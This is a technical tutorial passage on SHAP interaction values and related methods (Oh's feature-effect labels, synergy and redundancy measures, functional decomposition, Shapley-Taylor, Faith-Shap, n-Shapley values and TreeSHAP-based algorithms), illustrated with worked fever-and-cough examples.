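Even a negative interaction value that weakens a positive main effect can have two causes. The two features may substitute for each other, so that once one is present, the other adds nothing. Or one feature may cancel the other's effect, as the missing cough does to the fever's.

Oh uses a pair of simple functions to show that the interaction value can be the same in both cases. The fever-and-cough example can also show this. Suppose a second model outputs 80 if a patient has a fever, a cough or both, so its average output is 60. For a patient with both symptoms, either symptom alone brings the expected output to 80, and the core term is $80 - 80 - 80 + 60 = -20$. The table compares that patient with the fever-only patient in the original model.

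| | Original model, fever only | Either-symptom model, fever and cough |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of fever | 10 | 10 |
| Main effect of fever | 20 | 20 |
| Interaction entry | −10 | −10 |
| SHAP value of cough | −30 | 10 |
| Main effect of cough | −20 | 20 |

The fever's values are all the same in both cases, although the cough substitutes for the fever in one and the cough's absence cancels the fever's effect in the other. The cough's own values distinguish the cases, because the two features push the output in the same direction when they substitute for each other and in opposite directions when one cancels the other's effect.

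### A taxonomy of how features act

Oh turned this idea into a set of labels. For each feature in a prediction, the method uses three quantities, all based on the interventional value function:

- The *standalone effect*, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, is the effect of the feature when nothing else is known.
- The *in-context effect*, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, is its effect when everything else is known.
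- The *remaining-feature effect*, $v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, is the effect of all the other features without it.

The in-context effect minus the standalone effect is the interaction between the feature and all the others together. These three quantities determine which of six labels applies.

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | The standalone and in-context effects are both negligible | Cough in a model that uses only fever |
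| Standalone | The two effects are about equal | Fever in the model that adds 40 points per symptom |
| Amplified | The in-context effect is larger | Fever in a patient with both symptoms, original model |
| Redundant | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features supply at least half of the lost effect | The missing fever in a patient with neither symptom, original model |
| Gated | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features don't replace it | Fever in a patient without a cough, original model |
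| Reversed | The two effects have opposite signs | $x_1$ in $2x_1 - 3x_1x_2$ when $x_2$ is close to 1 and averages 0.5 |

To test the labels, Oh trained random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks on data from functions with known logic, such as "and" and "or". The labels matched the correct mechanism in 86% to 88% of cases. A rule that used only the feature's own effect and the sign and size of its interaction with the other feature was right about half the time. The rule was almost always right for amplified, reversed and standalone features, but it scored zero on redundant and gated ones because it could not distinguish between them. This score exaggerates the gap between the rule and the labels, since guessing between the two labels would have been right in about half of those cases.

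Much of the missing information is already in the Shapley values. When Oh gave the simple rule the sign of the other feature's effect, its accuracy rose to between 91% and 94%, higher than that of the new method. Unlike the new method, this rule requires knowing which feature is the partner. But the new labels can also be applied to another Shapley-based interaction index, with the summed credit of all the other features replacing the remaining-feature effect. This reached 88% to 91% accuracy, also without identifying the partner. An analyst who already has a full set of interaction values may therefore not need a separate method. Oh makes a similar point, presenting the labels as something that can be added to existing interaction values.

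The labels depend on which effects count as negligible. By default, Oh ignores effects smaller than a tenth of the standard deviation of the output. With that threshold, labels from the trained models agreed with labels from the true functions 95% of the time. Agreement fell to 60–70% with a threshold ten times smaller, because trained models contain many small accidental interactions.

On four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of features with nearly the same SHAP value and found that 45% to 57% of the pairs had different labels. The comparison used only 812 of 3,360 labels because it excluded inactive features and uncertain cases, so the share among all features could be different. It still shows that features with nearly equal SHAP values often behave differently. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two predictions of wine quality. Its effect hardly depended on the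 other features in one wine, but they amplified it in the second.

A feature can raise a prediction even when its interaction with other features is negative, as in one model of medical insurance charges. Smoking alone added about $18,800 to smokers' predicted charges. Its interaction with their other features added another $7,198 on average for those with a body mass index of 30 or more, though this figure comes from only seven people. For smokers with a lower index, the interaction averaged −$8,804, so smoking raised their predicted charges by about $10,000. The negative sign means only that smoking raised them by less than it would for an average person.

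As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and kept everything else fixed. The changes in the prediction had a correlation of 0.96 with the in-context effects. This confirms that the numbers describe the model's behaviour, but they don't show how stopping smoking would change a person's medical costs. Oh has not yet tested whether the labels help people understand a model.

### Synergy, redundancy and independence

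An earlier approach, from *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues, 2021), describes each pair of features across the whole dataset. It splits the importance of one feature, relative to another, into three percentages. Synergy is the part that relies on information from the other feature, as when a model needs both latitude and longitude to predict elevation. Redundancy is the part that the other feature duplicates, as with the temperature and pressure of gas in a sealed vessel, and independence is the remainder.

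The calculation treats a column of values as a vector with one entry per instance. Let $p_i$ be the SHAP values of feature $i$ and $p_{ij}$ its interaction values with feature $j$. Synergy measures how closely the two columns line up:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{(p_i \cdot p_{ij})^2}{\|p_i\|^2 \, \|p_{ij}\|^2}$$

Next, subtract from $p_i$ the part that is parallel to $p_{ij}$, and call the remainder $a_{ij}$. Doing the same for feature $j$ gives $a_{ji}$. Redundancy measures how closely these remainders line up:

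$$R_{ij} = (1 - S_{ij}) \, \frac{(a_{ij} \cdot a_{ji})^2}{\|a_{ij}\|^2 \, \|a_{ji}\|^2}$$

Independence is $1 - S_{ij} - R_{ij}$. The percentages can differ between the two features in a pair, because one may depend on the other more than the other depends on it.

In the fever-and-cough model, the SHAP values of fever are (30, 10, −30, −10) and its interaction values are (10, −10, −10, 10), which gives a synergy of 20%. Removing the interaction values from each symptom's SHAP values leaves its main effects. These are uncorrelated between the two symptoms, so redundancy is 0% and independence is 80%. Independence is high even though the model raises the risk only when both symptoms are present, because each symptom alone still changes the expected output.

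The either-symptom model gives the same percentages, because squaring removes the sign of the interaction. In that model, Oh would call fever redundant for a patient with both symptoms, while Ittner and colleagues would report no redundancy. The results differ because Oh calls two features redundant if one of them is enough for the model to reach its output, whereas Ittner and colleagues call them redundant if their contributions rise and fall together across the data.

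The formula needs a correction when features are strongly correlated. If fever and cough always occur together and the model uses only fever, conditional SHAP gives each symptom a value of 20 for a sick patient and −20 for a healthy one. The interaction values are (−20, 20), which is parallel to the SHAP values (20, −20), so the uncorrected formula gives 100% synergy for two duplicate features. To prevent this, Ittner and colleagues first remove any part of the interaction values that is parallel to the main effects. Here the main effects are (40, −40), so the correction removes the entire interaction and the duplicates count as fully redundant. In 2021 they were still working out the mathematics of this step.

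They tested the method on 1,000 simulated instances of the function

$$f(x) = \sin(2\pi x_1)\,\sin\!\left(2\pi\,\tfrac{x_2 + x_3}{2}\right) + x_4 + x_5$$

where $x_3$ is an exact copy of $x_2$. The copies came out as 100% redundant with each other, and $x_4$ and $x_5$ as 100% independent of everything else. The synergy of $x_1$ with each copy was 100%, but the synergy of each copy with $x_1$ was only 79%, which Ittner and colleagues attribute to the presence of the other copy. These results match how they built the function, but the test used the function itself instead of a trained model.

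A trained model may not use two nearly identical features equally. When Oh made one feature a near-copy of another, the trained models relied mainly on one of them, and the other was inactive in 72% of XGBoost's predictions. An analyst looking for features that duplicate each other in the data should also check their correlations.

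## How interaction values relate to the full function

SHAP interaction values cover single features and pairs, but a model can also combine three or more features. The interaction matrix still includes the effects of these larger combinations, because its entries always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Writing the whole model as a sum shows which entries include them.

### A model as a sum of components

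A functional decomposition writes a model as a constant plus functions of single features, pairs, triples and so on, up to one function of all $M$ features:

$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1 \dots M}(x_1, \dots, x_M)$$

We call each function in the sum a component. A component depends only on its own features, so everyone with the same age and blood pressure gets the same value for the age and blood pressure component. A feature's SHAP value can also depend on other features, so two patients with the same fever can get different SHAP values for fever.

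The same model has many decompositions. The product $x_1x_2$ is a single pair component, but it also equals $(x_1-1)(x_2-1) + x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which has a pair component, two single-feature components and a constant. A value function picks out one decomposition. The component of a set $S$ is whatever $v(S)$ contains beyond the components of the smaller sets inside $S$:

$$f_S(x_S) = v(S) - \sum_{L \subsetneq S} f_L(x_L) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

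Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that there is a one-to-one correspondence between value functions and decompositions of the model into components, provided that $v(S)$ depends only on the features in $S$ and equals the prediction when all features are known. Choosing a value function for SHAP therefore also determines how the model is divided into components.

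In the fever-and-cough model, the constant is the average output, 20. The single-feature components equal the SHAP main effects (20 or −20), and the pair component equals the core term (also 20 or −20). These equalities always hold in models with two features but can fail in larger ones.

### SHAP values as equal shares

The SHAP value of a feature is the sum of all the components that contain it, each divided by its number of features:

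$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \frac{1}{M} f_{1 \dots M}$$

This is because SHAP averages each feature's credit over all the orders in which the features can be revealed. A component of three features enters the value function only when the last of the three becomes known, and that feature gets all the credit. Each of the three comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the component on average. For the patient with both symptoms, fever gets $20 + 20/2 = 30$, and for the patient with only a fever, it gets $20 - 20/2 = 10$.

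Other measures include different amounts of the same components. Oh's standalone effect is the single-feature component $f_i$, and the in-context effect is the sum of every component that contains the feature, without dividing any component among its features. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) sorts a wide range of explanation methods in this way, calling the standalone effect "pure", the SHAP value "partial" and the in-context effect "full".

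The three can have different signs. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's sentiment score for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive SHAP value, because its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" raised the score by more than the word alone lowered it.

SHAP divides each component equally among its features because it only accounts for whether a feature is known. The component is missing until all its features are known, so there is no basis for giving one feature more than another. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) dispute equal division for the related task of explaining how the output changes when an applicant's features move from one set of values to another. They divide the interaction according to how much of its growth each feature accounts for along the way. For example, if the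 interaction is $x_1^2 x_2$ and both features rise from 0 to 1, equal division gives each feature 1/2. If the features rise together in many small steps, $x_1$ accounts for 2/3 of the growth and $x_2$ for 1/3. The objection is reasonable when the intermediate values are meaningful, as with income, but it applies to changes between two inputs and not to ordinary SHAP values.

### What happens when an explanation stops at pairs

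Suppose a model outputs 1 if a patient has a fever, a cough and a rash, and 0 otherwise. We want to explain the output of 1 for a patient with all three. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use a *baseline* value function, which sets every unknown feature to a fixed reference value. Here, that value is the absence of the symptom. Then $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains all three symptoms and 0 for every smaller set.

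All the single-feature and pair components are zero and the three-way component is 1, so each symptom has a SHAP value of 1/3. An explanation limited to single features and pairs has to assign the three-way component to them, and researchers have proposed several rules for doing so.

**SHAP interaction values.** The core term for fever and cough is 0 if the rash is unknown, because no pair of symptoms changes the output. If the rash is known, the core term is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. The Shapley interaction index treats fever and cough as one item, so the rash comes before them in half of the orders, and the index is 1/2. SHAP splits this into two entries of 1/4. Each symptom takes part in two pairs, so its main effect is

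$$\frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{4} = -\frac{1}{6}$$

The three pairs total 3/2 and the three main effects total −1/2, so the sum is correctly 1. But each symptom has a negative main effect, even though no symptom can lower this model's output.

**Shapley-Taylor.** *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) proposed an index that depends on the largest group size in the explanation, called its order. At order two, each feature gets its standalone effect, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, which is 0 here. For a pair, the index takes an ordering of all the features, finds the features that come before both members of the pair, and computes the core term with those features known. It then averages over all orderings. The rash comes before both fever and cough in a third of the orderings, so each pair gets 1/3. The three pairs add up to 1.

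SHAP values are the best additive approximation to the value function $v$ under a certain weighting of the feature sets. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends this to pairs of features by finding values whose sum within each set $S$ is as close as possible to $v(S)$. The sums must match $v$ exactly for the empty set and the full set.

In the example, symmetry means that every feature gets the same value $a$ and every pair the same value $b$. The full set requires $3a + 3b = 1$. The three sets with one symptom have a true value of 0 and a fitted value of $a$. The three sets with two symptoms also have a true value of 0, and their fitted value is $2a + b$, which equals $a + 1/3$. All six sets have equal weight, so the quantity to minimise is

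$$3a^2 + 3\left(a + \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2$$

The minimum is at $a = -1/6$, which gives $b = 1/2$. The squared error is 1/6, half that of the Shapley-Taylor values.

These values equal the SHAP interaction values, and the two methods agree for any model with three features. They differ with four features. If the output is 1 only when all four features are present, SHAP gives each pair a total of 1/3 and each feature −1/4, while Faith-Shap gives each pair 3/10 and each feature −1/5.

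All the indices are linear, so the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' values. They also treat interchangeable features alike and give zero to a feature that never changes the value function, both alone and in every pair. The table shows where they differ. Its first column lists the Shapley interaction index with ordinary SHAP values for the single features, before SHAP subtracts anything from them.

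| | Shapley interaction index | SHAP interaction values | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each feature in the example | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Value of each pair in the example | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| All values add up to the change in output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recursive rule for pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Single features get no share of larger interactions | No | No | Yes | No |
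| Best weighted fit to the value function | No | No | No | Yes |

Under the recursive rule, the interaction of fever and cough is the SHAP value fever would have if the cough were always known, minus its value if the cough were never known. In the example, these two values are 1/2 and 0.

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. If a model outputs 1 only when $n$ features are all present, the index values for all the pairs add up to $n/2$. With ten features, the pairs add up to 5, so each main effect has to be −0.4 for the total to equal the output of 1. They also consider a model in which each of three features adds 1 and the three together add a further $c$. The Shapley-Taylor values are 1 for each feature and $c/3$ for each pair. The SHAP main effect is $1 - c/6$, which is negative for any $c$ above 6. (The paper gives $1 - c/3$, which doesn't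 follow from its formula.)

Tsai and colleagues reply with an example in which Shapley-Taylor does badly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff and each pair subtracts 0.1, because its members may not cooperate, so the total payoff for all eleven is 5.5. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which suggests that the people contribute nothing individually and work well together. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the actual amounts of 1 and −0.1.

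The Shapley interaction index for each pair in this example is exactly 0. The core term for a pair is 1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 for each larger group. The index weights the ten possible group sizes equally, so the effect of requiring two people cancels the effect of poor cooperation. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small groups and Faith-Shap to middle-sized ones. The three indices therefore disagree even on the sign of the interaction for the same function.

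Each paper uses an example that suits its own index. Dhamdhere and colleagues' objection to negative main effects would also apply to Faith-Shap, which produces the same −1/6. Faith-Shap seems the better choice for a compact approximation of the model's behaviour across many sets of known features. Shapley-Taylor has the advantage that, at order two, its single-feature values are the components $f_i$, so each depends on only one feature.

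SHAP main effects are not these components, despite their name. In terms of the decomposition, the main effect and the total interaction of a pair are

$$\Phi_{ii} = f_i - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j<k<l} f_{ijkl} - \dots \qquad 2\Phi_{ij} = f_{ij} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} f_{ijk} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k<l} f_{ijkl} + \dots$$

The main effect contains parts of the larger components, which depend on other features, so a dependence plot can still show spread after an analyst subtracts every pairwise interaction.

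### From SHAP values to additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg define a sequence of explanations, the *n-Shapley values*, that starts with SHAP values and ends with the full decomposition. At $n = 1$ they are ordinary SHAP values, and at $n = 2$ they are SHAP interaction values, counting each pair's total once. To move up to order $n$, give every group of $n$ features its Shapley interaction index. Then adjust each smaller group $S$ by adding

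$$B_{n-|S|} \times (\text{sum of the indices of all groups of } n \text{ features that contain } S)$$

where $B_1 = -1/2$, $B_2 = 1/6$, $B_3 = 0$ and $B_4 = -1/30$ are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence in mathematics. They are the coefficients that keep the total equal to the prediction minus the average prediction at every order.

For the three-symptom model, at $n = 2$ each pair gets a value of 1/2 and each feature falls from 1/3 to $1/3 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1/2 + 1/2) = -1/6$. At $n = 3$, the group of three gets an index of 1, each pair falls to $1/2 - 1/2 = 0$, and each feature rises to $-1/6 + 1/6 = 0$.

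| Order | Each feature | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | | |
| 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The negative main effect at order two results from stopping at that order, and it disappears at order three. In general, the values at $n = M$ are the components of the decomposition that the value function defines.

Interaction values connect SHAP to generalized additive models, which are sums of curves, one per feature. Statisticians also allow components that depend on two or more features, and Bordt and von Luxburg define a model's order as the number of features in its largest component. They proved that for a model of order $n$, the $n$-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, all computed at order $n$, recover the components exactly. The result holds for the interventional value function even when features are correlated, but for the conditional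 value function only when they are independent.

If a model contains no interactions larger than pairs, all the pairwise indices agree. So if two of them, computed with the interventional value function, give different answers, the model contains larger interactions. Agreement doesn't rule out larger interactions, because SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap agree on every three-feature model, including those with a three-way interaction.

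In the simplest case, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model, which has no interactions, on a prediction task from US census data and estimated its SHAP values with the standard sampling software. When plotted against a feature, the values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve for that feature. For a second model, which classifies each person by the most similar people in the training data (k-nearest neighbours), the SHAP values for age were scattered. The scatter shrank as they raised the order from 1 to 2 to 4, and at order 10, the number of features, the values formed a single curve.

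### How much interaction trained models contain

Bordt and von Luxburg also measured how far trained models depend on interactions. Their measure is the average size of a component's feature set, with each component weighted by its average magnitude. An additive model scores 1. In the fever-and-cough model, every patient has two single-feature components of magnitude 20 and a pair component of magnitude 20. Leaving out the constant, the score is

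$$\frac{1 \cdot 20 + 1 \cdot 20 + 2 \cdot 20}{60} \approx 1.33$$

They compared four kinds of classifier on four small datasets: an additive model, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and k-nearest neighbours. The additive model was nearly as accurate as the others. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. But the models with the most interaction were not the most accurate. K-nearest neighbours had a very high degree of interaction and tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

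So a trained model can contain many interactions that don't improve its accuracy. Four datasets are too few to show how common this is, but it means that a strong interaction in a model is weak evidence of an interaction in the world. A high score also doesn't make a model hard to explain in every sense. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that someone can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by listing the neighbours.

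Components that involve many features are also hard to estimate. The value function is an average over data, and the formula for a component adds and subtracts many such averages, so their errors accumulate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of one interaction among a chosen number of features. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but a precise estimate would have needed an impractical number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed interactions among fewer features that weren't in the function.

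The same happened with a real model, a nearest-neighbour classifier, where using 500 samples per average produced spurious interactions among four and five features. Using 5,000 samples gave almost the same overall picture as using all 133,549, although many of the small individual components were still imprecise. A report of high-order interactions should therefore state how many samples went into each average and whether using more samples changed the result.

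### Partial dependence plots from the same components

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, reached the interventional decomposition from a different direction. They looked for a rule that would make the components unique without using game theory. Their rule is to take any set of features $S$ and average over those features' values in the data, while holding the other features fixed. The components that involve at least one feature in $S$ must then add up to zero:

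$$\sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \int f_T(x_T)\, p_S(x_S)\, dx_S = 0$$

Here $p_S$ is the distribution of the features in $S$. Under this rule, averaging over a feature removes the components that include it and leaves the rest unchanged. Hiabu and colleagues proved that exactly one decomposition satisfies the rule.

The rule explains partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output at each value of one feature. Averaging over all the other features leaves only the constant and the feature's own component, so the plot shows $f_\emptyset + f_i(x_i)$. The SHAP value leaves out the constant and adds to $f_i(x_i)$ an equal share of each interaction involving that feature. An analyst can therefore calculate both from the same set of components.

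Separating the components can reveal an effect that a SHAP value hides. Hiabu and colleagues use the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The components are

$$f_\emptyset = 0.6 \qquad f_1 = x_1 - 0.6 \qquad f_2 = x_2 - 0.6 \qquad f_{12} = 2x_1x_2 + 0.6$$

For an instance with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the component of $x_1$ is 0.4 and the pair component is −0.8. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is its own component plus half of the pair component, which is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

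Hiabu and colleagues go too far in concluding that, when features are correlated, an explanation of one prediction can't be meaningful unless it specifies all the interactions. The zero is a correct total, and it misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that the feature has no effect. The cancellation also occurs when features are uncorrelated, so correlation isn't its cause. In that case, the SHAP value of $x_1$ in this function is $x_1(1 + x_2)$, which is zero whenever $x_2 = -1$.

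The same cancellation affects feature rankings. The usual bar chart averages the magnitude of each SHAP value after the components have offset each other. Hiabu and colleagues suggest adding up the magnitudes of the components' shares instead. In the fever-and-cough model, this raises the bar for each symptom from 20 to $20 + 10 = 30$. In the model that adds 40 points per symptom, the bars stay at 20, so the two models now have different charts.

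An analyst can also delete components. Removing every component that involves cough from the original model leaves an output of 40 for a patient with a fever and 0 for one without. Each value is the average output over patients with and without a cough. Hiabu and colleagues propose deleting components in this way to remove the influence of protected features such as gender or ethnicity. This relies on their assumption that the protected features influence the other features and not the reverse.

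### What the values determine about the model

Models that work differently can have identical SHAP values, and even identical pairwise values. The table compares the three-symptom model with two others, one that adds 1/3 for each symptom and one that outputs 1 if the patient has at least two of the three symptoms. All three models output 1 for a patient with every symptom and 0 for a patient with none. The values shown are for the patient with every symptom, again using the baseline value function. Each cell lists the value for each feature, then for each pair, then for the group of three where there is one.

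| Model | Components | SHAP value | SHAP main effect and pair total | Shapley-Taylor, order two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1/3 per symptom | 1/3, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |
| At least two symptoms | 0, 1, −2 | 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3 |
| All three symptoms | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 | 0, 1/3 |

The SHAP values are the same for all three models. SHAP interaction values separate the last model from the others, but make the "at least two" model look additive. Its pairs have a core term of +1 when the third symptom is unknown and −1 when it is known, so the average is zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this case to argue for their Shapley-Taylor index, which detects the interaction. But that index gives the same values for "at least two symptoms" and "all three symptoms", so it cannot distinguish those two models.

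Only the components distinguish all three models. A model of this kind has eight outputs, one for each combination of symptoms. The constant and the seven components are eight numbers, and adding the constant to the components within a set of symptoms gives the output for that set. With the constant included, SHAP values give four numbers and pairwise values give seven, which is too few to determine eight outputs in general.

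Explaining more patients can distinguish the two models. A patient with only two symptoms has an output of 2/3 in the additive model and 1 in the "at least two" model, so the explanations differ. SHAP values for every possible input would determine the whole function, because the values in each row and the constant add up to the output, but that table would be no shorter than a list of the outputs. Components give a shorter description when most of them are zero, because each one applies to every instance with the same values of its features.

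The difficulty is the number of components. A model with $M$ features has $2^M$, including the constant, so 10 features give 1,024. The mortality model's 79 features give about $6 \times 10^{23}$, of which 82,240 involve three features or fewer.

Many models never use most of these combinations. In an example from Hiabu and colleagues, a model is the sum of two trees, one that uses features 1 and 2 and another that uses features 3, 4 and 5. Treating the model as one function of five features requires 31 averages, but handling the trees separately requires only $3 + 7 = 10$. Another option is to exclude large interactions before training. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that has a coefficient for each feature and each pair of features, but none for larger groups.

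### How the value function changes the components

The components also depend on the value function, even for a fixed model. In the three-symptom model, the baseline value function leaves only a three-way component. The interventional value function gives a different result if each symptom occurs independently in half of all patients. For the patient with all three symptoms, $v$ is 1/8 with no symptoms known, 1/4 with one known, 1/2 with two and 1 with all three. The constant and each of the seven components are then 1/8. The SHAP main effect of each symptom changes from −1/6 to 5/48.

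The statement "this model has no pairwise interactions" is therefore true under one value function and false under the other. Both value functions describe the model accurately, but the baseline version compares this patient with a patient who has no symptoms, while the interventional version compares the patient with the whole population.

Conditional values can create interactions in a model that has none, as they did for the two symptoms that always occur together. Bordt and von Luxburg give the example $f = x_1 + x_2$, with two normally distributed features that have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. The interventional components are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$. The conditional components are

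$$f_1 = (1+\rho)\,x_1 \qquad f_2 = (1+\rho)\,x_2 \qquad f_{12} = -\rho\,(x_1 + x_2)$$

Each single-feature component includes part of the other feature's effect, and the pair component corrects for this double counting. With $\rho = 0.8$, an instance with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ gets conditional SHAP values of 1.4 and −0.4, although $x_2$ is at its average and adds nothing to the output.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested a larger case with the function

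$$2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

and a fourth feature that the function ignores. They explained the instance in which all four features equal 1. When the features were uncorrelated, the baseline, interventional and conditional explanations agreed. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional single-feature effects were about equally large for all four features, including the unused one. Calculated from the function, they are 6.5 for each of the three features it uses and 6.4 for the one it ignores. The interventional effects are 2, 2, 2.9 and 0.

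Statisticians often use another rule, called functional ANOVA, which requires each component to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) splits each component equally among its features, as SHAP does. The resulting shares equal ordinary SHAP values when the features are independent, but can differ when they are correlated.

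## Computing interactions in tree ensembles and language models

Like exact SHAP values, exact interaction values depend on the value function for all $2^M$ sets of features. The mortality model has 79 features, which makes too many sets for any computer to evaluate one by one. For tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, algorithms can use the structure of the trees to compute the exact values with far less work. For other models, including language models, researchers estimate interactions from a limited number of queries.

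### Handling one leaf at a time

A decision tree's output is a sum over its leaves, in which the leaf that the instance reaches contributes its value and every other leaf contributes zero. SHAP values add up in the same way, so an algorithm can handle each leaf of each tree separately.

For each leaf, the path-dependent value function assigns a factor only to the features on the path from the root. If a feature is known, its factor is 1 when the instance satisfies the split and 0 when it doesn't. If the feature is unknown, its factor is the share of training instances that took the branch towards the leaf.

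In the fever-and-cough tree, only the leaf for patients with both symptoms has a value above zero. Its value is 80, and at each split on the way there, half of the patients take each branch. For a patient with both symptoms, this leaf contributes 80 × ½ × ½ = 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when one is known and 80 when both are.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, goes down each tree once and tracks what share of all feature subsets reaches each leaf. It keeps a separate record for each subset size because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. At the leaf, it takes one feature out of the record, averages over the subsets of the others, and multiplies that average by the leaf's value and by the change in the removed feature's factor. The fever's factor changes from ½ to 1, an increase of ½. The cough's factor is ½ if the fever comes first and 1 if the cough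 does, which averages to ¾. The fever's SHAP value is therefore 80 × ½ × ¾ = 30, as before.

Let $M$ be the number of features, $T$ the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in any tree and $D$ the maximum depth. Direct calculation takes time proportional to $TL2^M$, while TreeSHAP takes time proportional to $TLD^2$. TreeSHAP's time doesn't depend on $M$ because a path of depth $D$ involves at most $D$ features. For an ensemble of 1,000 trees with a depth of 10 and 100 features, $D^2$ is 100 and $2^M$ is about $10^{30}$. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP explains a prediction from such a model in 0.08 seconds.

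### Pairs from two runs per feature

Under the recursive rule, the total interaction between features $i$ and $j$ is the difference between the SHAP value of $i$ with $j$ fixed as present and its SHAP value with $j$ fixed as absent. TreeSHAP can compute both by running once with every split on $j$ following the instance's value and once with every split on $j$ averaging the two branches. Half of the difference between the runs gives the SHAP interaction values of $j$ with all the other features at once.

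For the patient with both symptoms, fever's SHAP value is 40 in one of the two runs for cough and 20 in the other. Half the difference is 10, which is the value in the interaction matrix.

Repeating this for every feature takes $2M$ runs, so the running time scales as $TMLD^2$. The mortality model needs 158 runs instead of a separate calculation for each of its 3,081 pairs of features. The value for $i$ with $j$ always equals the value for $j$ with $i$, apart from rounding, even though the procedure does not enforce this. A programmer can therefore check the code by comparing the two values.

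### Faster algorithms for trees

*GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) adapts the method to graphics processors, which carry out many identical small calculations at the same time. It splits each tree into its root-to-leaf paths and processes the paths in parallel. A feature can't interact with anything on a path where it doesn't appear, so each path needs extra runs only for its own features. This reduces the computation for all pairs from $TMLD^2$ to $TLD^3$.

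For SHAP values, one graphics processor was 13 to 19 times as fast as 40 ordinary processor cores on medium and large models, but hardly faster on small ones. For interactions, the largest gain was 340-fold, on a model of clothing pictures with 784 pixels each, where the time for 200 pictures fell from six hours to one minute. Only part of that gain comes from the hardware. The rest comes from skipping absent features, which Mitchell and colleagues note ordinary processors might also be able to do.

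Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, extended the calculation to groups of any size. Their algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, stores the subsets that reach a leaf as a polynomial. For the leaf worth 80 and the patient with both symptoms, it is

$$20\,(2+y)(2+y) = 80 + 80y + 20y^2$$

The 20 in front is the leaf's contribution when nothing is known, and each 2 is the factor by which learning one symptom multiplies it. On the right, 80 is the contribution with both symptoms known, $80y$ covers the two sets with one known symptom (40 each), and $20y^2$ covers the set with none. The powers of $y$ separate the subsets by size, and dividing by $(2+y)$ removes one symptom. The algorithm needs only one pass through the tree, but the amount of computation grows with the number of groups and is $TLD\binom{M-1}{s-1}$ for groups of $s$ features.

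TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times as fast as direct calculation on a credit dataset with 20 features, but no faster on a housing dataset with eight. In one housing prediction, latitude had a positive SHAP value, but most of it came from its interaction with longitude, so the house's exact location mattered, not how far north it was. In one credit prediction, interactions weakened at groups of five features, and groups of six and seven contributed almost nothing.

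*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, May 2026) uses a probability instead of keeping track of subset sizes. It treats each feature as becoming known at a random moment between 0 and 1. If the fever becomes known at moment $p$, each other feature is already known with probability $p$. The fever's SHAP value is its average effect over all moments. In the example, the fever adds 20 if the cough is unknown and 40 if it is known, so its expected effect at moment $p$ is $20(1-p) + 40p = 20 + 20p$, which averages to 30.

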